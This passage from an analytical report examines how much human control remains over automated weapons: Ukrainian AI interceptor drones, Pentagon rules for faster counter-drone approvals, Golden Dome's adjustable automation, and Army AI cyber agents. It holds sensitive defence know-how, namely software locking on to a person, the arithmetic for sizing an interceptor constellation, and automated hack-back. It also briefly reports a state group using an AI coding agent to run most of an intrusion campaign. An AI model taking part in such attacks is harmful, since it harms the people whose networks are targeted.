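|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Person | Person, on a screen | Radar gives its position and a person clicks "Start" |
| Flying towards it | Person | Software | Software |
| Recognising it or locking on | Software | Software | Software |
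| Final approach | Software, once the pilot orders it | Software | Software, which then waits |
| Order to strike | Person, at the end | Person, apparently before launch | Person, who clicks "Intercept" |

The P1-SUN Long interceptor drone can detect a target up to 800 metres away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). SkyFall trained the drone's software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, which no peacetime test programme could have supplied.

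Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in June that MaXon's system automates 95 per cent of the process. That figure is a poor measure of human control, because the other 5 per cent includes the decision to attack. When the operator makes that decision matters more. According to Kyiv Post, Fedorov said that the operator selects a target and authorises the engagement, and the system then does the rest. If so, the operator approves a track on a screen before the interceptor's camera has seen the object. However, DroneXL describes two buttons and a final strike order, so there may be a later check.

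The LITAVR interceptor slows down a few hundred metres from its target and follows it until an operator confirms the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026). This lets the operator decide later and with better information, but the interceptor loses time and needs a working radio link at that point. As of July, F-Drones had not yet tried this system in combat.

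In all three, a person selects each target, so they would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. SkyFall says it is also testing interceptors that launch by themselves when radar detects an attack. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, imagines walls of such interceptors working without pilots, according to DroneXL (2026). An interceptor that launches automatically could still wait for an order to attack, as the LITAVR does.

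SkyFall's tests also offer some evidence that work on narrow defence spreads to other targets. In the forest where it demonstrated its interceptor, the company used AI to help attack drones find a minivan and then a colleague playing a Russian soldier. The software locked on to him and waited for the pilot's order. One developer was applying automated targeting to drones, vehicles and people at the same time. But it is unclear whether the attack drones reused any of the interceptor's software, and Ukraine would want better attack drones even if Russia had no Shaheds. The New York Times report describes human confirmation as an ethical limit rather than a technical one, but adds that telling friendly soldiers from enemies is still a major challenge.

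### Results so far

Ukraine stops most drones. In February, interceptor drones made 70 per cent of the Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security. But people still do much of the work of intercepting drones. By June, SkyFall had counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes among thousands of interceptions.

| Period in 2026 | Propeller-driven drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped |
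|---|---|---|
| September | No comparable figure | About 55% |
| October | 89% | 66% |
| 22–28 November | 91%, including decoys | 77% |
| Early December | 95–100% | At least 80% |

All these figures come from Ukrainian officials. The October row is from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The first and last rows are from Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). The last row is the commander-in-chief's summary rather than a count, and he also said F-16s shoot down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones. The Ukrainians have therefore improved quickly with pilots doing much of the hardest work. Even so, 255 jet-powered drones got past them in one week of November, and the F-16s are short of missiles.

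A loss of communications added another reason to automate. Between 14 and 24 October, restrictions disrupted Starshield, an American military satellite service that many of the fast interceptors depend on. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 77 to about 74 per cent, according to Institute for the Study of War figures reported by Antena 3. The drop was small and may have had other causes, but an interceptor that can finish its mission without a link would be less vulnerable to such a failure.

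The Emirates had intercepted 755 of 812 drones, or 93 per cent, by 3 March, according to official figures collected by Reuters (2026). Fainberg and Fadlon (2026), in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, report rates above 95 per cent up to the ceasefire on 8 April, but warn that censorship makes them hard to verify. Official figures also do not show how much the defenders automated. When the Gulf states ran short of missiles, Ukraine offered cheap interceptor drones without AI and sent 201 military advisers. This suggests that a country with enough trained people can avoid much of the cost problem without giving up human control.

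### The Pentagon's rules for faster approval

The United States has fewer drones to deal with at home, but unauthorised flights over its bases have increased. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) to lead the Pentagon's work against small drones. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported that issues over radio frequencies and safety reviews had delayed such weapons.

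The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, which printed the Pentagon's announcement, and ExecutiveGov set out the main rules:

- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and weigh it against the risk of using the weapon.
- They must use relevant approvals and test data from other services and federal agencies to speed up comparable decisions.
- If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, they issue an interim or conditional approval while the paperwork continues.
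- Anyone who denies a request must sign a written explanation and send it to JIATF-401.
- If nobody acts on a request within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days.

A corrected copy dated 5 November tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. It also removes references to a deputy general counsel who would have coordinated legal support. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of JIATF-401, the task force responsible for speed.

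The memorandum makes refusing a weapon more work than approving it, because only an official who refuses has to write a justification for the task force. There is a reasonable case for this, since in the past an official who blocked a weapon may have faced no consequences when a drone got through, while one who approved it could be blamed for an accident. Lawyers also have some protection, because their ten days do not start until they have the information they need. But if testing is incomplete, an official under pressure may find it easier to call the risk "manageable" than to defend a refusal.

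#### How an approval can travel

The rule about reusing approvals could carry a permission from one setting to another. Imagine an automatic gun that shoots down small drones:

1. The Army tests it at a desert base and clears it for "defence of an installation against small drones".
2. JIATF-401 stores the test results and safety measures, as the memorandum requires.
3. An air base beside a town asks for the same gun. Its officials must use the Army's documents, and they may not repeat the safety review if the configuration and use case are the same.
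4. An official who worries about the town has to argue that it is a material change that creates a new risk.
5. If the air base gets its approval, the next base can cite two precedents.

In this example, automatic fire can come into use near houses without anyone deciding that it is safe there. Much depends on how precisely the first reviewers described the use case. The Patriot's automatic logic spread in a similar way from a nuclear defence system to airspace full of aircraft.

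Reuse can also prevent accidents. If JIATF-401 keeps good records of hazards, the other services should learn of a fault that one discovers, whereas Patriot's stayed with the testers. The rule does more to help move a machine to new places than to widen its role, because switching a gun from human approval to automatic fire would probably count as a new configuration and justify another review. The Pentagon's announcement does not mention autonomy, and the same rules would also speed up approval of a hand-held jammer.

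#### Getting a weapon and being allowed to fire it

The memorandum does not change the rules for operational use, so a base may get a counter-drone weapon sooner without gaining any new authority to fire it. Those rules include the law that lets the military act against drones at certain sites in the United States. DoD Inspector General (2026) lists these sites, which include those for missile defence and for protecting the presidential line of succession. JIATF-401 also works under a manager for unmanned systems whose authority does not extend to the operational use of forces, according to *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department).

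But Hegseth had already loosened the operational rules. In December 2025 he replaced about ten older memoranda with new guidance for American territory (Department of War, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*). Commanders no longer have to wait for a drone to reach the boundary of their base (Smith, 2026, *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*). This widened the area in which people may act but did not change what a machine may decide. If a commander later used an automatic weapon under the same guidance, it could be allowed to act over the larger area too. Many such weapons would probably qualify for the exception in Directive 3000.09, because they fire at objects near a crewed base.

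### The people who sell the weapons

Some manufacturers expect the human role to shrink. According to Barrett, Hiatt told the Air and Space Cyber Conference that humans would be "in the loop" at first, but would eventually just start the process and end up outside the loop. Epirus would benefit from this because its weapons can engage many drones quickly without using up scarce missiles, and waiting for a person to approve each shot would lose part of that advantage. SkyFall and MaXon have a similar interest in persuading buyers that their software works.

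Hiatt may still be right about where the technology is going. He said only that officers would need to trust directed-energy weapons before using them, not that the weapons are ready to act alone. In his example, an officer with seconds to respond chooses the weapon and presses the button. Customers have resisted this kind of change before, as buyers of the Super aEgis II did.

### Aircraft, debris and crowded radio frequencies

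Civil aviation strongly constrains automatic drone defence in peacetime. Jamming a drone can disrupt the radar, radio and GPS of passing airliners, according to Vincent (2026) in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. Five federal departments signed an agreement in November under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace. Hegseth said that work on the southern border had shown lasers could operate safely alongside civil aviation. But a laser test at Fort Bliss, in Texas, caused an uproar because nobody had coordinated it with the FAA, according to Briefly's *Defending the Homeland*. An automatic counter-drone weapon would need reliable information about air traffic at all times.

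Air defences can still hit friendly aircraft in wartime. In March Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake, CSIS reports. It is not clear whether an automatic setting was involved, but the crowded sky made identification harder. Interceptor drones add to the crowding. A defender who sends up 167 interceptors against 100 Shaheds has more friendly drones in the air than hostile ones, and a gun that fires at anything small and fast could shoot down its own side's interceptors.

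Wreckage from intercepted drones can harm people and property below. Gulf states intercepted more than 500 drones in the first 36 hours of the war and still suffered deaths, fires and damage to civilian infrastructure, according to Norsk Luftvern's *The Gulf's Baptism by Fire* (2026). Falling wreckage caused only part of this harm, since some drones and missiles got through. Within the United States, JIATF-401 prefers weapons that do little damage to their surroundings, because some battlefield methods are unsuitable there, its director said in the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*. A person can wait a few seconds for a drone to pass a school before shooting, but software could do this only if someone had given it a map and a rule about where to hold fire.

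Jamming is limited by the military's need for permission to use radio frequencies. The autumn memorandum supports AI software that would help coordinate and authorise frequency use, which could remove some of the delay. More jamming would threaten the links between interceptors and their operators. This may encourage designers to let interceptors finish an attack without a link, but an operator who has lost contact can no longer approve the strike or call it off.

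## Golden Dome: a national missile shield with adjustable automation

As part of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the whole country, the United States hopes to hit nuclear missiles from orbit, which it would have to do within about three minutes of their launch. A country can train more people to approve every shot at slow drones, but more people would not help with a deadline this short. The general in charge of Golden Dome says the military will be able to turn up the shield's automation as a threat grows.

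### The plan, the stages and the money

President Trump ordered the shield in January 2025, under the name "Iron Dome for America". His order covers "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", whether from China, Russia or a smaller power such as North Korea, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*.

The Pentagon has not published a full design for Golden Dome. Officials have described satellites and radars that track missiles, interceptors on the ground and possibly in orbit, and a command network that connects them. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the task force preparing Golden Dome for operations, said the network would allow "any sensor, best shooter", according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. For example, a satellite could spot a missile, a distant radar could track it,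 and a battery that had not detected it could fire.

Phalanx, by contrast, has its radars, computer and gun on one mount. On a national network, the people at a launcher would depend on sensors they may know little about. The network could check one kind of sensor against another, which the Patriot batteries of 2003 could not do. But one wrong classification could also reach every launcher in the country.

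Much of the network will connect existing weapons. Space Force General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, called its command system a "glue layer" on top of the existing ones, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*. The Army planned to start by defining what human operators do at each terminal of its air defence network, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). It also planned to redirect a test campaign for the defence of Guam towards adding AI and autonomy to those systems for Golden Dome. One would expect such reuse if narrow defences lead to wider ones.

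The idea of orbiting interceptors is older than Phalanx and owes little to it. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) recounts that the Air Force started a programme for them in 1961, and that the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative later produced a design called Brilliant Pebbles.

Guetlein has described two stages, according to El Cronista. The first, due by 2028, should deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack intended to kill a country's leaders before they can order a response). Defense Daily suggests that this stage could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska plus some Patriot and other batteries. The second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein wants cheaper weapons partly because firing multimillion-dollar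 interceptors at cheap targets is unsustainable, as the Gulf states found with drones.

Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Of this, $743 billion would pay for 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which could engage only ten intercontinental missiles launched together, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Each interceptor would last about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. Guetlein replied that the estimate did not reflect "what we're building". The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong.

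Congress had approved roughly $24 billion by May 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that for 2027 the White House requested only $398 million in the ordinary budget and left $17.1 billion to a reconciliation bill, which cannot be filibustered in the Senate. In November the programme was still running on reconciliation money from 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

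The Space Force has awarded 12 companies up to $3.2 billion to develop prototype space interceptors. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Guetlein has said he would drop these interceptors if they cost too much, and that Democrats, who have questioned the project, take control of Congress in January. The space interceptors are therefore the least certain part of Golden Dome, although they are also the part with the strongest argument for automatic fire.

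### How many seconds are left to decide

An intercontinental missile's flight has three phases, which the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes:

- **Boost:** the motors burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright plume.
- **Midcourse:** the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps among decoys.
- **Terminal:** the warheads fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

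Hitting the missile during boost is attractive because it is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads. The time available for a decision is

time to decide = latest useful interception − earliest possible firing − interceptor's flight time

Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds. Sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor 500 km away, travelling at 4 km a second, needs 125 seconds to reach it, which leaves 10 seconds to decide whether to launch the interceptor.

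This estimate is still too generous, because no interceptor starts at full speed. The American Physical Society assumed an average acceleration of ten times gravity, at which an interceptor takes about 41 seconds to reach 4 km a second. It therefore arrives about 20 seconds later than it would if it flew at full speed all the way, which turns the 10-second margin into a 10-second shortfall.

The same calculation for other missiles gives these results, in seconds:

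| Missile | Latest useful interception | Earliest firing | Time to decide, full speed at once | Time to decide, with acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 180 | 45 | 10 | −10 |
| Hwasong-15 (North Korea, liquid fuel) | 285 | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| Hwasong-18 (North Korea, solid fuel) | 165 | 45 | −5 | −25 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 | 45 | −70 | −90 |

The American Physical Society supplied the times for the two North Korean missiles. These times apply to defending most of the United States. Protecting Alaska or northern cities would require an earlier interception. The society's firing times allow for clouds, which can hide a missile until it is about 7 km up. Lair and colleagues included the fast-burning missile because the physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that an adversary could build one.

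A negative number means that an interceptor 500 km away would arrive too late even if it fired automatically, and the defender would need a closer one. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so the defender would need a great many to always have one close, and most would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment.

#### What a human decision costs

Lair and colleagues' model gives the number needed. Leaving out the size of the launch area, which hardly matters in their North Korean example, it comes to

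interceptors = missiles × 4R² sin L ÷ (v × t)²

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *L* the northernmost latitude to cover, *v* the interceptor's speed and *t* the time between its release and the end of the missile's boost. Take four missiles that burn for 100 seconds, launched from North Korea at up to 42.9 degrees north. If the defender releases its interceptors 30 seconds after launch, they have 70 seconds to travel and can cover 280 km. The formula gives about 5,640 interceptors, and Lair and colleagues' own figure is 5,646. Releasing them after 15 seconds cuts the number to 3,830, and waiting 45 seconds raises it to 9,141.

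Allowing time for human judgement is therefore possible but expensive. The American Physical Society estimated that stopping ten Hwasong-18s would take about 16,000 interceptors if they fired almost automatically and 36,000 if someone had 30 seconds to decide. At the Congressional Budget Office's average of $22 million per satellite, the 20,000 extra interceptors would cost $440 billion. This figure is only a rough guide because the office priced a different design, and it excludes the cost of replacements every five years.

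The Congressional Budget Office's $1.2 trillion estimate probably assumes that interceptors would fire automatically. The office did not state how long after a missile's launch they would be released, but Lair and colleagues' modelling suggests about 15 seconds, with "functionally no decision time". That is well short of the 45 seconds that the American Physical Society thinks sensors need. If Lair and colleagues are right, the constellation would have to be even larger to give anyone time to approve a shot.

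AI could also give people more time to decide. If better software produced a reliable track in 30 seconds instead of 45, a commander could have 15 more seconds. The American Physical Society thinks machine learning might help with this, though nobody has measured by how much. Programme managers short of money would be tempted to buy fewer satellites instead of giving the commander the extra time.

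All of this applies less to ground-based interceptors that hit warheads in midcourse. A missile from North Korea takes about 40 minutes to reach Boston, so officers have minutes to consider a single launch. Missiles fired from a ship near the coast would leave much less time. For most of the first stage, however, the argument for automation depends on the number of missiles rather than their speed.

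### Which interceptor takes which missile

With several missiles in the air, the defender has to decide which interceptor to use on each. The obvious choice can be a bad one. Suppose that two interceptors have these chances of destroying two missiles:

| | Missile 1 | Missile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor A | 90% | 80% |
| Interceptor B | 80% | 10% |

Sending interceptor A to missile 1, its easiest target, leaves interceptor B with a missile it can hardly reach, and the defence destroys one missile on average. Sending A to missile 2 and B to missile 1 destroys 1.6 on average. With 20 interceptors and ten missiles, there are about 670 billion ways to assign one interceptor to each missile. Software can find the best assignment without trying them all, but no officer could do so in the time available.

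Getting the right numbers into the table is harder, partly because an attacker can launch cheap rockets alongside the real missiles to draw interceptors away, or release decoys that coast with the warheads. The defender also has to decide what to protect first, and usually can't tell during boost where a missile is heading. The software needs criteria for when to fire a second interceptor at a missile and when to leave it to a later layer of the defence. Some of these choices are judgements about whose lives to protect, which people would have to turn into rules before an attack.

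Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, say this part of Golden Dome has received too little attention. They support the programme and write from the industry's point of view. They complain that the government has been buying sensors and interceptors but not the rules that connect them. They may be overstating this, since some companies working on space interceptors were competing to write the software to control them. The Insider reported on 1 December that the Pentagon had dropped three of those companies, including SpaceX, after poor results in the first round.

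Gopalaswamy and Dant are right that nobody could approve each shot in a large attack, but a person could make one decision about the whole attack. An officer might confirm that North Korea has launched ten missiles at the United States and let the computer assign interceptors to them. A similar division of labour seems most useful against drones. Allowing time for even one human decision would require more interceptors in the boost phase. With ground-based interceptors, it might require only a clear display and a well-trained crew.

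### Who turns the automation up

On 14 September 2026, at a conference of the Air and Space Forces Association, Guetlein said that control of Golden Dome can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant, who quote him, object that he described "a slider without deciding who moves it".

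Aegis already has such a slider, which the ship's captain controls. A national system has no obvious equivalent of the captain. The Army's Space and Missile Defense Command is to operate Golden Dome in support of Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the American homeland, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Officials have not announced who or what will be able to change the setting. It could be either command, the defence secretary, the president, or software that changes it after detecting several launches.

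#### On what warning

Satellites may need 30 seconds or more to detect a launch, and interceptors have to leave shortly afterwards. If a commander had to turn up the automation after detection, that would use up the seconds automation is supposed to save. Someone would have to turn it up earlier, with only intelligence or rising tension as a warning. The alternatives are to let the software change its own setting, which effectively makes firing automatic, or to leave the automation turned up all the time.

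A decapitation strike would also be a problem for the first stage. It is a surprise by definition, so it would probably come while the system was at its peacetime setting, much as the frigate Stark's Phalanx was in standby when the ship was attacked in 1987. The strike might also kill or cut off the people with authority to change the setting. In the Congressional Budget Office's version of the shield, each layer could operate independently if it lost contact with national command. This makes the shield harder to disable, but someone must decide in advance what an isolated layer may do.

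These considerations make it attractive to set the automation high and leave it there. An adversary that worked out what triggers a change in the automation level could also exploit that trigger, perhaps by staying just below the threshold or by staging launches that make the system waste interceptors.

#### Whether anyone could turn it down

Lowering the shield's level of automation should be technically easy, but militaries have not always done so with other weapons. Aegis crews have been quick to turn off automatic fire, whereas the US Army kept using Patriot's automatic mode for years after the 1991 Gulf War. In a nuclear crisis, an official would be blamed for lowering the automation if an attack followed, but would be blamed for leaving it unchanged only if the shield fired by mistake.

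The choice between human approval and automatic fire may be partly made long before a crisis, when Congress decides how many satellites to buy. With 16,000 interceptors, the United States could in theory engage ten Hwasong-18s automatically. If a commander took 30 seconds to decide, each missile would require 3,600 interceptors, and the same constellation could engage only about four. Switching to human approval would therefore more than halve the number of missiles the system could engage.

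The Pentagon is also looking for software that works at any level of automation. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" to combine satellite images, radar and other data into alerts about missiles and threats in space. According to Military Times, the alerts should come with confidence scores and support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". They should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

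Buying one product for all three uses lets people test the software while they still check its alerts, and crews do not have to learn a second system in an emergency. The military could also move from human approval to automatic action without buying or developing anything new. The confidence score would then matter a great deal. An analyst who sees "90 per cent" can ask what the other 10 per cent might be, but in an automated workflow someone has to choose the score above which the system acts.

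The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 might slow such a change. An orbiting interceptor that defends a continent does not fit well within the directive's exceptions for defence, so a fully automatic mode would apparently need approval from senior officials. However, they could approve it, and the rewritten directive may have different exceptions.

### The case for automatic interception

Some supporters think the slider is irrelevant. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that Golden Dome's command system has to be fully autonomous because the timelines are so short (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The figures above largely support her on boost-phase interception of fast-burning missiles, but not on intercepting a few warheads in midcourse.

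Others want less automation. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said AI would help to "rapidly present options to decision-makers", according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). An executive at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One (2025) that humans could move from in the loop to on the loop for fire control, and that the crew could shrink from a dozen people to two. His company had a commercial interest in the idea, having proposed its own constellation of 2,000 space interceptors. Missile defence also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude.

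The moral argument for automation is stronger for missile defence than for most weapons. An interceptor destroys a missile that has nobody on board. Failing to fire could let a million people die, while firing at a decoy would only use up a satellite, so few people would want an officer to hesitate.

Automatic interception might even give leaders more time for their most important decisions. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence gives senior decision-makers time and options in a crisis. A president who expected the shield to stop a single missile would be under less pressure to retaliate before knowing who had fired it and why. On this view, automating individual interceptions helps humans keep control over the decision to go to war.

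This depends on how well the shield works. The American Physical Society notes that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, because one warhead can destroy a city. A president who doubted the shield would feel nearly as much pressure as before. Supporters often cite the success of missile defences in the Middle East, and the Atlantic Council opens its case with them. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* argues that this record is no evidence that Golden Dome will work. Iron Dome stops short-range rockets, which are slower and simpler than intercontinental missiles. Its success may have helped win support for Golden Dome, since Trump's order used Iron Dome's name, but it does little to show that the new system can be trusted to fire by itself.

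### False alarms and falling warheads

The claim that interceptors destroy only weapons is true only if they fire only at weapons, which Patriot did not do in 2003. Lair and colleagues warn that a system with 15 seconds to act could attack a small research rocket or a peaceful space launch, which might have people on board.

Frederick Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, argues that after the defence could first fire, it would usually need at least another 30 seconds to determine whether a rocket is an attacking missile. Lamb also chaired the American Physical Society's study, so the paper and the study are not independent. But his conclusion that automation increases the risk of firing by mistake follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the system detects 300 harmless launches a year and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. If it were always on automatic, it would fire at a harmless rocket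 about once every three years. Launch notices would reduce the risk, but any shot fired in a year without a real attack would be a mistake.

The best argument for Guetlein's peacetime setting is that harmless launches happen all the time, while nuclear attacks have been extremely rare, so human approval prevents far more errors in peacetime than it causes missed interceptions. The balance changes in a crisis, but harmless launches may continue, and nervous officials may be more willing to assume that a launch is an attack.

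A mistaken shot could also endanger more than the rocket it hit. Many interceptions of North Korean missiles would happen over China, and interceptors that missed could come down in China or Russia. The Chinese and Russian governments would have minutes to work out what was happening.

Even a correct decision to fire can endanger people, because an interceptor may stop the missile's motor without destroying the warhead, which then falls short of its target. The American Physical Society notes that a warhead bound for the United States could land in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States. It would probably hit a less populated area than the city it was aimed at, so firing would usually still be right. But whoever writes the interceptors' rules would also be deciding how much risk to impose on other countries.

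### Satellites, Russia and China

An interceptor that can hit a missile in space can also hit a satellite. The American Physical Society says such interceptors could reach all satellites, including those about 36,000 km up in geosynchronous orbit. To attack satellites instead of missiles, the United States would need different targeting data and new orders, but not necessarily new weapons. Other countries cannot inspect those orders, so they are likely to plan for what the hardware can do.

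A term used in the debate about how they might respond is "strategic stability". The Congressional Research Service (2025) defines this as a situation in which no nuclear power has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build more of them (arms race stability).

In an arms race, Russia and China can add missiles for much less than the United States can add interceptors. The American Physical Society estimates that one extra missile in a salvo costs the attacker about $20 million and could force the defender to spend 1,000 times as much. Russia and China could also build missiles that burn faster. In Lair and colleagues' model, with interceptors released after 30 seconds, cutting the burn from 190 seconds to 100 multiplies the number of interceptors needed per missile by about five. A shorter burn also leaves less time for human judgement. An arms race over burn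 times would therefore push the United States towards automatic fire even if nobody there wanted it.

Crisis stability is more disputed. The Congressional Budget Office thinks that either Russia's or China's current missiles could overwhelm the version of the shield it assessed. But if the United States struck first and destroyed most of those missiles, a modest shield might stop the few that were left. A Russian or Chinese planner who feared this would have a reason to launch early. Russia has repeatedly said that Golden Dome undermines strategic stability, and Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, has called it highly provocative, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty.

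American officials reply that they are reacting to others. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, said adversaries had already put interceptors in space. A spokesperson later said he meant weapons such as anti-satellite missiles and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm, which are very different from thousands of orbiting interceptors. Supporters also point to the number of missiles already aimed at the United States. The Atlantic Council cites estimates of 460 intercontinental missiles in China and 330 in Russia, and a projection of 50 in North Korea by 2035. China and Russia have expanded or modernised their forces without a Golden Dome in orbit, so cancelling it would probably not end the competition.

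Adjustable automation adds its own risk because rivals cannot see how the software is set. They can often see when a country disperses its bombers or sends submarines to sea, and when it stands down. During a crisis, Moscow or Beijing would have to assume that the shield was fully automatic, and Washington would have no easy way to prove that it had turned the automation down.

The short time available during boost could also encourage the military to act before a missile is launched, which planners call "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the military is increasingly using AI in systems that predict launches and identify what it could disable to prevent them. The article traces the term to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the Army and Navy, who wanted such methods to be part of missile defence. Disabling another country's missiles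 because of a prediction would go far beyond interception and could start the war it was meant to prevent. No public information about Golden Dome indicates that it would do this automatically.

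## US Army Cyber Command: AI agents that defend military networks

Blocking a network connection by mistake is easier to reverse than hitting the wrong rocket with a space interceptor, because a network operator can lift the block in seconds. Partly for this reason, software has blocked suspicious traffic by itself for decades. The US Army now wants to delegate more to software. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, is training AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with software tools) to do the jobs of its cyber staff. In October 2026 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that a human was still in the loop for all of this work. He also described a plan to loosen the agents' restrictions step by step.

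### A ladder of actions

Automated defences can respond to an intrusion in several ways, some much harder to undo than others.

| Action | What the software does | Harm if it is wrong | Is automating it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Tells an analyst about suspicious activity | The analyst wastes time | No |
| Block | Refuses traffic from an address, often temporarily | A legitimate connection fails | No |
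| Isolate | Cuts a computer off from the network | Someone loses the use of it | No, many commercial products can do it |
| Patch | Changes a program to close a flaw | Other programs may stop working | Installing suppliers' patches is routine, but letting AI write them is new |
| Deceive | Leads the intruder to fake files or machines | The defender's own staff may rely on fake information | Fixed decoys are old, but agents that adapt them are new |
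| Act outside the network | Disables the attacker's computer | A bystander's computer may fail, perhaps in another country | Yes, people have mostly done this |

The first five actions take place on the defender's own network. The last is hack-back, which raises legal questions that the others mostly avoid.

The order is only a rough guide to danger. Isolating a computer that controls an air defence battery could do more harm than a bad patch on an office laptop. Even routine steps can cause widespread damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

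Much of the Army's AI has stayed at the lowest level of autonomy. EIN Presswire's *Speed as a Weapon*, an Army article from June 2026, describes NimbusAI, a tool that finds and summarises threats. A soldier then decides how to stop them.

### From a contest in Las Vegas to automated attacks

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested some higher levels of autonomy in 2016. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, rival computer systems searched programs for flaws, patched their own copies and attacked the flaws in their opponents' copies, all without human help. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these systems could handle only the types of program and flaw that the contest specified, not the varied software of real networks.

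DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge concentrated on defence. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA awards AI contracts* (2024), its aim was to find and fix flaws automatically on a large scale, and DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each to compete. DARPA reported that in the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and patched 68 per cent. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. This showed that AI could do useful repair work on real code. The final was a weaker test of defence during an attack, because the systems never had to decide whether to cut off a machine that someone was using.

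Attackers were improving too. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty targets. The group had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026).

American officials often cite the opponent's speed as the reason to automate. In TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey said that the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed. The argument for Phalanx is similar, but a missile's speed sets a firm limit on how long a crew has to respond, while the time available to respond to an intrusion varies enormously. Chinese spies spent months inside the networks of the Office of Personnel Management before the United States discovered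 the theft of millions of security files in 2015. If anyone had noticed that intrusion, a person would have had plenty of time to approve a response. Speed matters more when malicious software can spread to other computers within seconds, or when thousands of attacks arrive together, the cyber equivalent of a saturation attack.

### The spring exercise

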